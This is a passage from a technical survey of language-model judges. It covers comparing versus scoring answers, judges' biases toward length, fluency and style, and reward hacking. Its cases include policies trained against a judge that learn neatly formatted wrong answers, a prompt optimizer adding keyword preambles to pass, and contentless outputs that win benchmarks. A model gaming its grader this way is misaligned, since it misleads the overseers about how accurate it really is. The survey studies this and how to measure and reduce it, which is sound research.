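The advantage of comparing answers also disappeared in a stricter test, where the judge compared all six pairs among four answers. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% by comparing and 26.2% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% by comparing and 79.8% with separate scores. These samples are small, and GPT-5 recovered far more with separate scores on them than on the 5,000 prompts, so the conditions evidently differed a lot. The results show only that comparing helps a great deal in some cases and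 not at all in others.

Developers can also get finer distinctions without comparing answers, by averaging the scores a judge might give. Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and developers usually take the most likely. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score for both is 7, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known preferred answer. Using the average instead of the most likely score raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o.

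GPT-4o did even better, at 90.5%, when it compared the answers. Smaller judges often did better when they scored each answer separately, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to be more powerful to make use of the second answer.

### Why comparing is both more sensitive and more easily distracted

People also notice more when they compare. Webb and Picinali (2025) write in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* that listeners who compare two sounds generally give more sensitive and less noisy results than listeners who rate each sound directly. But people who compare also become more sensitive to differences that the evaluator wants to ignore.

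A simple model makes this clearer. Let *q* be how well an answer meets the standard and *s* how attractive its style is, and let *b* be the weight that the judge gives to style. When the judge compares A and B, its verdict depends on the sign of:

$$D = (q_A - q_B) + b\,(s_A - s_B)$$

A wins whenever D is positive, however small. If the judge scores the answers separately in whole numbers, rounding usually removes a small D. In the invented cases below, A's overall impression on the judge is always worth 5.2 points, and an assertive tone adds 0.3 points to B's.

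| Answer B | Impression of B | Comparing | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse, same tone | 5.0 | A wins | Tie, 5 to 5 |
| Slightly worse, assertive tone | 5.0 + 0.3 = 5.3 | B wins | Tie, 5 to 5 |
| Much worse, assertive tone | 3.0 + 0.3 = 3.3 | A wins | A wins, 5 to 3 |

When the two answers have the same tone, comparing them reveals a real difference that doesn't show up in their scores. When B is assertive, the judge picks the worse answer in a comparison, and scoring prevents this error only because the scores don't distinguish the two answers. If B is much worse, tone makes no difference in either format. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for decisive comparisons between answers whose average scores barely differ. This gap is between two formats, whereas the gap in the previous section was between a judge and a check.

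Rounding can't fully explain this, though. When the failing answer was assertive in Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test, the separate scores still ranked the passing answer higher rather than tying the two, while the comparisons often got it wrong. In terms of the model, *b* seems to be larger when the judge sees both answers.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that a judge comparing two long answers may simplify the choice by looking at a few conspicuous features, as psychologists have found people often do when a choice is complicated. A judge that sees a single answer can compare it only with the instruction. The PREPAIR experiment supports this account, because GPT-4o-mini became much more accurate when it wrote its notes on each answer separately.

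Other answers in the prompt can also affect a verdict when they should be irrelevant. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 judges rank three answers, then replaced one answer and repeated the ranking. The order of the two remaining answers reversed in 7% to 17% of cases. Some reversals may be random variation, but none could have happened if the judge had given each answer a fixed score, independent of the others.

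The better format therefore depends on how the answers differ. If they differ mainly in quality, comparing them detects small improvements. If they are about equally good, or if the worse one has a more attractive style, comparing them can reward the style. Tripathi and colleagues recommend scoring each answer separately when judging correctness and compliance with instructions, which rule-based checks usually test too.

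### Reading is different from counting or running code

Changing the format can't remove every disagreement with a rule, because the grader is still a language model reading text. A program can count the paragraphs in an answer, but a judge given only the text has to estimate the number or work it out as it writes its verdict. The same applies to code. Suppose a function is meant to return the median of a list but fails when the list has an even number of items. A unit test with four items exposes the fault, but a judge that doesn't run the function has to notice the missing case in code that may look tidy.

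Some developers split the checks between rules and a language model. *VerIF* (2025), a system for checking answers during training, uses simple rules for word counts, paragraph counts and required keywords, and a language model for style, tone and other matters of meaning. Others leave every check to the model. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), the prompt for a baseline judge includes instructions to check word counts, look for forbidden keywords regardless of capitalisation, and fail an answer for a single violation.

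Judges can sometimes check such rules accurately. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with programs on all 300 checks in a sample. If the sample was representative, the true rate of disagreement is probably below about 1%. A judge that preferred a four-paragraph tax summary may therefore have counted the paragraphs correctly but given the result too little weight, as the judges in Jeong and colleagues' experiment did when they described a flaw and then ignored it.

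### Questions that the judge can't answer

A judge can't give much weight to an error that it doesn't recognise. Krumdick and colleagues studied this with 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 business and finance questions that professionals wrote, along with correct answers. Six models answered every question, and experts marked the 1,200 answers, failing any that contained an error.

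In one question, a company takes out a two-year telephone lease that starts on 1 April 2023 and costs $21,000 in total. It pays $3,000 at the start and the rest later. The correct expense for 2023 is nine months' share of the cost, or $7,875. A program could check for that number. A judge that can't apply the accounting treatment may accept an answer that reports the $3,000 payment as the expense, since the explanation can sound just as professional as a correct one.

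Krumdick and colleagues separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. They measured each judge's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When GPT-4o graded answers one at a time, its kappa was 0.46 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.13.

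Questions a judge can't answer may also be harder to grade, which would explain only part of the difference. When GPT-4o received a correct answer written by an expert, its kappa on the questions it couldn't answer rose from 0.16 to 0.81. The questions and the answers to grade were the same, so most of the difficulty must have come from not knowing the right answer. The estimates are uncertain by 0.13 or 0.14 either way, much less than the increase of 0.65.

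Comparing answers didn't remove the problem. The researchers built pairs with exactly one correct answer, and GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it couldn't. They warn against using these figures to claim that comparing answers works better than grading them singly, because a pair with one right and one wrong answer can be fairly easy to judge. On the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its kappa was 0.16 when it used its own reference answer and 0.83 when it used an expert's.

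A model can write the reference, as long as the reference is correct. GPT-4o references that experts had verified worked nearly as well as human ones, while subtly wrong references led judges to reject correct answers. Even among the 40 references that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 had wrong answers or faulty reasoning.

Krumdick and colleagues also measured each judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. On average, judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The difference was largest when they had no reference answer or had written it themselves. That makes sense, because a model that makes a mistake when answering a question is likely to accept the same mistake when grading.

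A judge with poor knowledge can still be useful for ranking models, as in Remeli and Hardt's SimpleQA test, because its errors can average out over thousands of comparisons. They don't average out when someone relies on a single verdict, or when the errors consistently favour the same kind of answer.

### Length, fluency and style

An answer's language is one feature that can bias a judge. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on multiple-choice questions with known answers, which professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Each judge chose between a right and a wrong option, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right option was also in English than if it was in the other language, so the language of the options caused some of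 their errors.

When the question was not in English, Aya-Expanse-32B still favoured English options almost every time, while M-Prometheus-14B favoured options in the language of the question.

A judge may prefer an answer because it resembles what the judge would write itself. *Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and fluent, familiar text has low perplexity. For M-Prometheus-14B, Zhou and colleagues found only a modest correlation, around −0.3 to −0.4, between the judge's preference for an option and the difference in perplexity. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge favoured an English option more strongly over a Chinese one than over another English one, so familiarity explains at most part of the bias.

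Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Tripathi and colleagues' prompt said that length must not influence the evaluation, but their smaller judges still often preferred the wordy version. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 instead corrects the results afterwards, with a length-controlled win rate that adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. An adjustment like this can also remove some deserved credit if the extra length contained useful information.

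Landesberg tried a related correction on five judges' separate scores. Adding answer length to the statistical model raised recovery by 2.6 points on average, because it broke ties. But it broke them without regard to quality, and agreement with the reference labels on which answer was better fell by 3.7 points. Correcting the scores without length had almost no effect on recovery, because a correction that keeps the answers in the same order can't change which one comes first.

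The style corrections in Remeli and Hardt's study also brought only modest improvements, but style may distort results more after training, because training can make wrong answers more plausible. Correcting for one feature still leaves a judge open to exploitation through others. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) obtained high win rates, including length-controlled ones, with outputs that had no content.

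### Choosing between two failures

A judge can prefer an answer that the rule rejects without making a mistake. If both tax summaries fail the rule because they have four paragraphs, the judge can reasonably prefer the clearer one, which then gets the same full win as an answer that met every requirement.

An evaluator could add a "both fail" verdict, but the usual win-rate formula would still count it as half a win for each model. To record both failures, the evaluator also has to grade each answer against the standard. A judge can do this one answer at a time or with a rubric, though it can still misjudge any criterion.

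## What happens to the two measures when a model is trained to please the judge?

When a judge's verdicts are used as the reward, training makes the model produce more of whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers. A judge that only evaluates finished models also makes errors, but training hasn't steered the models towards them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a small model that was learning to solve school mathematics problems, with a larger model as its judge. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the small model had to find the total. It correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted this answer, which an exact-match check would have failed.

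### How training selects the judge's errors

Suppose the policy answers that problem eight times and gets it right twice. The judge accepts both right answers. It also accepts three of the six wrong ones, whose only fault is a slip in the last sum, and rejects the other three. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the reward *r* of each answer counts only in relation to the other answers to the same prompt:

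$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The update makes an answer more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. The values depend on which grader supplies the reward:

| Answers | Number | *A* when the judge gives the reward | *A* when an exact match gives the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, but the judge accepts them | 3 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
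| Wrong, and the judge rejects them | 3 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

With the judge, training reinforces a convincing wrong answer exactly as much as a right one, and this group has more convincing wrong answers than right ones. The next batch therefore contains more answers of both kinds and fewer that the judge rejects. The policy needs no information about the judge for this to happen, as long as the judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects others. Training stops favoring the accepted answers only when the judge gives every answer in a group the same verdict.

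Accuracy may also rise at first, because the judge rewards correct answers too. Later results depend on whether the policy can more easily learn to write correct answers or wrong answers that the judge accepts. A small model that often makes arithmetic mistakes may learn to write tidy solutions much more easily than correct ones.

Training with a pairwise judge can reinforce an answer even when every answer in the group is wrong. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward each answer by the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. If all eight answers were wrong, an exact-match check would give each one 0, and the update would favour none of them. A pairwise judge still ranks them, so training favours the wrong answer that the judge ranks highest. If the judge always picks a winner, the average reward in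 a group is always one half, so it can't show progress. Liu and colleagues therefore track progress by comparing the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

Researchers first measured this process with reward models, which learn from human choices to predict which answer people will prefer. Human labels were too expensive to serve as the true standard, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its preferences, then optimized policies for the proxy's score. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the "gold" score from the large model rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the proxy.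 Gao and colleagues interpreted the gap between the two scores as a sign of how far the policy had exploited the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a 2026 paper, notes that the rise and fall also appears when developers train directly on preferences without a reward model.

Some of that difference would arise even if the proxy had no systematic flaw. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score that equals true quality plus random noise. Picking answers with high scores then partly means picking answers whose noise happened to be high. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected true quality only 1 point above average. But with this kind of noise, true quality would keep rising with the proxy score, so its eventual fall must have another cause.

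The same selection can work on a prompt instead of a model's parameters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge graded a model's explanations while an automatic optimizer rewrote the model's instructions. The optimizer added a fixed preamble full of keywords the judge favoured, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.

### A judge's pass rate beside a hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens to a judge's pass rate and to true accuracy when a model trains on its own judgments. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and then judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected one for the same question and trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.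 To measure true accuracy, Zhou checked whether the final answers exactly matched the answer key, and did not use the results in training or show them to the judge.

On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Exact-match accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between them grew from about 51 points to about 74.

Zhou kept the accuracy low on purpose by switching off the policy's reasoning mode and allowing it to return only a final answer and a trace in a fixed format. Without that restriction, the same model got 84% of the questions right on a related test set. The experiment shows what can happen when a policy makes many mistakes, but most developers would not set up a mathematics model this way.

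The size of the gap follows from three quantities. Let *a* be the accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate and *m* its false-negative rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). The judge passes a share 1 − *m* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones:

$$\text{judge's pass rate} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy *a* leaves:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am$$

Before training, the accuracy *a* was 0.209 and *f* was 0.651. The judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers, so *m* was 0.036. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507. Subtracting the accuracy from the judge's pass rate gives the same figure, 0.716 − 0.209 = 0.507.

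Most of the final gap existed before training, so only the increase of about 23 points can count as evidence of exploitation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which tries to predict before training which flaws in a judge a policy will exploit, likewise counts only the rise from the start. The starting values also explain why the training went wrong. Wrong answers made up 0.515 of the 0.716 that the judge accepted, or 72%, so if the training questions resembled the test questions, most of the answers that the training favoured were wrong.

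Training then raised the judge's false-positive rate. In the most conservative of the three runs, the rate rose from 65.1% to 90.6%, while the judge still accepted about 96% of right answers. The gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 31 percentage points to 6, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

Since the model was judging itself, the judge might have become more lenient as it trained. Zhou tested this on 128 questions by having the model from before training judge the new answers. It accepted 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65%, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, and they were neatly structured solutions with faulty arithmetic.

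### The ceiling and the control

The gap can't exceed 1 − *a*, because the false-positive rate is at most 1 and the false-negative rate is at least 0. Zhou calls this a falsifiable bound, but if both pass rates come from the same outputs, no data could break it, since no pass rate can exceed 100%. What the experiments do reveal is how close training comes to the ceiling. The table uses the accuracy before training:

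| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off, GSM8K | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off, GSM8K | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on, related mathematics questions | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

A policy that is usually right gives few wrong answers, so even a poor judge can't overstate its accuracy by much. The judge in the third row still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, so the small gap there doesn't mean the judge is careful.

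As a control, Zhou repeated the training with the same data and method but used exact match to choose the preferred answers. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap moved by less than 1 point. When the judge chose the preferred answers, its pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the judge's verdicts, rather than DPO or the answer format alone, caused the inflation.

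The effect doesn't appear in every run. Zhou ran the same procedure five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed the same, and in the other two it didn't rise. All five runs used the same starting model and judge, so whether the policy found the judge's errors depended on chance.

The gap can also widen without any update to the model. A small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them without running them. When Zhou took one program at random, the judge's pass rate exceeded the unit tests' pass rate by 20 points. When the judge selected the one it judged best of the 16, the difference was 59 points. The selected programs passed the unit tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for random programs.

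### Other judges accept the same errors

A developer might hope that a second judge would catch the answers that fool the first. Zhou had other models grade the wrong answers from one of the runs, before and after training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
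| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| The first three judges, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

None of the other judges took part in the training, yet all of them accepted more wrong answers afterwards. The policy had learned something more general than one model's quirks. Llama's increase was much smaller than the others', so the transfer is only partial and the choice of second judge matters.

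Requiring all three judges to agree helped less than expected because they tended to accept the same wrong answers. All three accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if their errors had been independent. Using the three-judge panel as the reward increased the share of wrong answers accepted by all three from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel went from accepting 56% of them to accepting 85%.

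### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the policy's answer if it was unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in the prompt. Both figures come from a subset of 128 questions. On all 1,319, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

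A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on these problems, which was about 7% here. The actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the judge that was supposed to solve the problem itself must have been taking its solution largely from the answer it was grading.

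Zhou also used the independent judge as the reward, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Removing the judge's errors from the reward stopped the policy from exploiting them, but the policy's accuracy at arithmetic stayed flat.

In effect, this method replaces the judge's impression with an exact match to an answer key the judge writes. It needs a task with a short final answer and a judge that can solve it. Conditions here were favourable because the judge solved 93% of problems that the restricted policy mostly got wrong. On the programming problems, having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

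### A judge that had the answer key

A correct reference answer helps a judge grade, as Krumdick and colleagues found, but it doesn't make the judge safe to train against. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident during 16 training runs, which covered four models and four reward mixtures. In 12 of the runs, part or all of the reward came from GPT-4o, which compared the policy's answers with the correct answers to questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require several pieces of information.

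In one run, Qwen3-4B was trained on HotpotQA alone, and little changed for about 400 steps. Then its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, which was not in the training data, rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. On HotpotQA it rose from about 30% to about 95%. This did not happen in any other run.

Su checked the answers by searching for the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of all the answers passed this check. Of the answers marked correct, 85% failed it. (The summary at the top of Su's post gives 6.7% as a share of the "correct" answers, which doesn't match the table.) Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o's rate is 31.3% on the sample when the training curve reaches 95%, so 31.3% is the safer figure to use. Even that is about 25 points above the check's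 rate, whereas before training GPT-4o's rate was slightly below it.

The policy had started to write long answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context". Random variation in the judge can't explain the result, because five repeated gradings gave nearly the same totals. To test whether the format was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat the answers of several models in a similar style without changing their content. The untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and other models gained about as much. Reformatting lowered the exploiting policy's score by 4 points on HotpotQA but raised it by 10 points on SimpleQA. The policy therefore evidently hadn't found the style the judge scores highest, although Su takes the HotpotQA drop as a sign that it had. The test also assumes that GPT-4o didn't correct any answers while reformatting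 them.

Su later switched to a judge with a five-line prompt and hasn't seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new prompt is safer, because 11 of the 12 runs with the old judge had no problem either.

### Two verdicts on the same computer tasks

The rule's pass rate need not stay flat while a judge's rises. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark whose rules inspect the computer after each attempt to check whether the agent completed the task. They used four rewards in separate runs: OSWorld's rules and three model judges, including SeekJudge, which they had built. They scored every training attempt with both the run's reward and the rules, so both pass rates describe the same outputs.

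The table gives the results for the policy Qwen3-VL-8B over 75 training steps, averaged over tasks in a web browser, a slide editor and the operating system. The unconfirmed rise is the increase in the judge's pass rate minus the increase in the rules' pass rate. All figures are in points.

| Reward | Rise in the reward's pass rate | Rise in the rules' pass rate | Unconfirmed rise | Gap at start | Gap at end |
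|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge was stricter than the rules at the start of training and much more lenient by the end. Partway through, the gap between the two would have been zero, even though the policy was already moving towards the judge's errors. CUAJudge reads many screenshots at once, a weakness that may have contributed. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues added more screenshots from the same attempt, always keeping the one that showed whether it had succeeded. Of the attempts the judge accepted, the share that had really succeeded fell from 56% to 45%.

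OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise of the three judges, but training with it raised the pass rate under the rules no more than training with CUAJudge did. A gap that hardly grows can mean that the policy learned little.

SeekJudge had a modest unconfirmed rise and good results on new tasks. Agents trained with it succeeded on 31.6% of the test tasks by OSWorld's rules, compared with 30.2% for agents trained with the rules themselves and about 25% for agents trained with the other two judges. Averaged over both policies that the team trained, SeekJudge led the rules by 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15. Agents trained with the rules did best on the training tasks, but there were only 12 to 24 of these for each kind of software, so the agents may have learned solutions that didn't carry over. A reward can evidently be useful even when the gap grows by 4 points.

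The comparison somewhat favours SeekJudge. Before training, its developers fitted the last stage of its scoring to the rules' verdicts on about 1,000 attempts at these tasks, which would tend to keep it close to the rules. The rules can also be wrong, so some of the "unconfirmed" successes may have been real. In a separate set of about 1,000 attempts, a different judge and the rules disagreed on 71. A person reviewed those 71 without knowing which verdict was which, and agreed with the judge on 48.

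### How quickly a policy finds the errors

How soon exploitation begins might depend on how much more capable the judge is than the policy, or on the judge's quality regardless of the policy. Wang tried to separate these explanations by training two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K with eight judges. The experiment covered 12 combinations of policy and judge, most with two to four runs. The judges saw no reference answer and replied only yes or no.

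To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error the policy had used up:

$$h = \frac{f_t - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

Here *f*₀ is the false-positive rate at the start and *f*ₜ is the rate at step *t*. If a judge accepts 26.5% of wrong answers at the start, *h* reaches 0.5 when it accepts about 63%.

The clearest test compares two combinations. The 0.5-billion policy with a 3-billion judge reached *h* = 0.5 after about 26 steps, while the 1.5-billion policy with a 7-billion judge took about 90. If the difference in capability determined the speed, the first combination should have taken at least as long as the second, because its judge was further ahead of the policy, both in size and by Wang's measure of skill. This result and a second pair of combinations both count against that explanation, but Wang concludes that 12 combinations are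 too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

The evidence on how far exploitation goes is a little firmer. Wang measured each judge's skill before training as the chance that it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one. More skilled judges tended to have lower values of *h* late in training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 and a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Larger judges also held up better within a family of models. But three judges from different families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ended with *h* at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, so size alone is a poor guide. Gao and colleagues had also found that the proxy mattered more than the policy. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters produced almost the same difference between proxy and gold scores.

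The judge's pass rate and the accuracy of the 0.5-billion policy on 200 held-out problems changed as follows over 150 steps:

| Judge | Judge's pass rate | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 35 → 91 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 24 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 14 → 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 27 → 58 |
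| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 26 → 73 |

The starting accuracy in Zhou was 33%, which would put the ceiling on the gap at 67 points. Two of the gaps exceeded that because accuracy fell during training, which raised the ceiling. The starting accuracy therefore limits the eventual gap only if the policy doesn't get worse.

Wang also trained both policies with exact match as the reward. The larger one gained 5.4 points of accuracy, while the smaller one gained 2.2, too little to distinguish from zero. When the smaller policy's accuracy stayed flat under a judge, the judge may not have been the cause, because even exact match, a perfect reward, barely helped that policy. This doesn't explain its fall to 9% under the weakest Qwen judge, since accuracy had no similar fall with exact match.

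A rise in a rule's pass rate can also mislead. Over 50 training steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points when it sampled answers at random, as in training. When it gave its most likely answer, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, with an interval that included zero. The policy had mostly become more consistent, producing its usual answer more often. Greater consistency could also explain some of the improvement that Wan and colleagues recorded on training attempts, though their results on new tasks are a check against this.

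Wang's policies and judges were small, and a judge that replies with one word may be easier to fool than one that reasons first. Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction, and that he checked the results.

### Win rates and rule-based pass rates from the same training

The studies by Zhou, Su, Wan and Wang all compare two pass rates, so only the grader changes, not the format. There is much less evidence about a judge's win rate, partly because evaluators usually measure win rate and pass rate on different prompts. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes how judges grade the answers on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, while programs grade those on IFEval and IFBench. Training runs with a pairwise judge are also scarce, partly because they are slow. Liu and colleagues found that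 they took about six times as long as runs with a judge that scored answers singly.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) does report both kinds of measure for the same trained models. Its starting point was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each prompt the model wrote two answers, a grader chose the better one, and DPO trained the model on the choices. The graders included two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and a checklist method in which a judge, helped by small programs where possible, scored each requirement of the prompt separately. The IFEval figures are the shares of prompts on which an answer met every requirement:

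| Grader used in training | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | Win rates with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5% | 75.0% | |
| Skywork | 68.0% | 75.8% | Strong rise on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard |
| ArmoRM | 70.2% | 73.8% | Clear rise on AlpacaEval, modest or mixed on Arena-Hard |
| Checklist | 72.6% | 77.3% | Rise on both |

In the Skywork row, the judge's win rate rose and the rule's strict pass rate fell, as one would expect from exploitation, but the loose pass rate rose slightly. The trained model may simply have added a friendly introduction or bold text more often, which could fail a strict check but not a loose one, and wouldn't make the answer worse in other ways.

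The checklist method kept both measures from falling, but only after a correction. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The developers then required, in every checklist, that the answer address the request directly.

Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment had the opposite result: training on the rules raised the pass rate and lowered the win rate. These two studies are the clearest published cases with both measures, though there may be others. They compare models only before and after training, not at checkpoints in between. The judge and the rules also graded answers to different prompts, so nobody can calculate a gap from the published figures. From the strict IFEval results, the check-implied win rate of the Skywork-trained model against its starting version is 47.75%. Calculating the gap would also require a judge's win rate on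 those same IFEval answers, which the paper doesn't report.

Collecting the missing data would take little beyond computing time. A developer could save the model at regular intervals during training, have each saved version and a fixed opponent answer the IFEval prompts, and score the answers with both IFEval's checking program and a pairwise judge.

A gap between a win rate and a pass rate would be harder to interpret than a gap between two pass rates. Zhou's policy has an accuracy of 20.2% after training, compared with 20.9% before, which implies a win rate of 49.65% for the trained version if ties count as half a win. Even if the two versions never answered the same question correctly, both would be wrong on 58.9% of the questions, and any overlap in their correct answers would raise that share. If the trained version's errors were more convincing, a pairwise judge that always preferred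 the more convincing error on those questions could raise its win rate by more than 29 points without ever choosing a wrong answer over a right one.

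## What can a gap show when no rule can decide the answer?

No program can decide whether medical advice is sound or whether a short story is good. When developers train a model on such tasks, they have no answer key like the one Zhou used, so a judge usually supplies the reward, often with a rubric. To check this judge, developers can use people or a second judge as a reference. The gap is then the training judge's figure minus the reference's figure on the same outputs. It shows that the two disagree, but not which is right.

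Such a gap is easiest to interpret when the two evaluations differ in only one way. If two judges apply the same rubric to the same answers, the gap comes from the judges. If the same judges evaluate the same answers with and without the rubric, it comes mainly from the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) makes both comparisons.

### Two judges with the same rubric

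The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One medical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that the judge credited. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b, with all other settings the same.

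A panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising almost to the end of training, but the panel's score did not. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Training against even a weak judge therefore helped at first. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the reward and the panel's score stayed close together.

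To find out how much of the new reward was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated an *exploitation rate* every 25 steps:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

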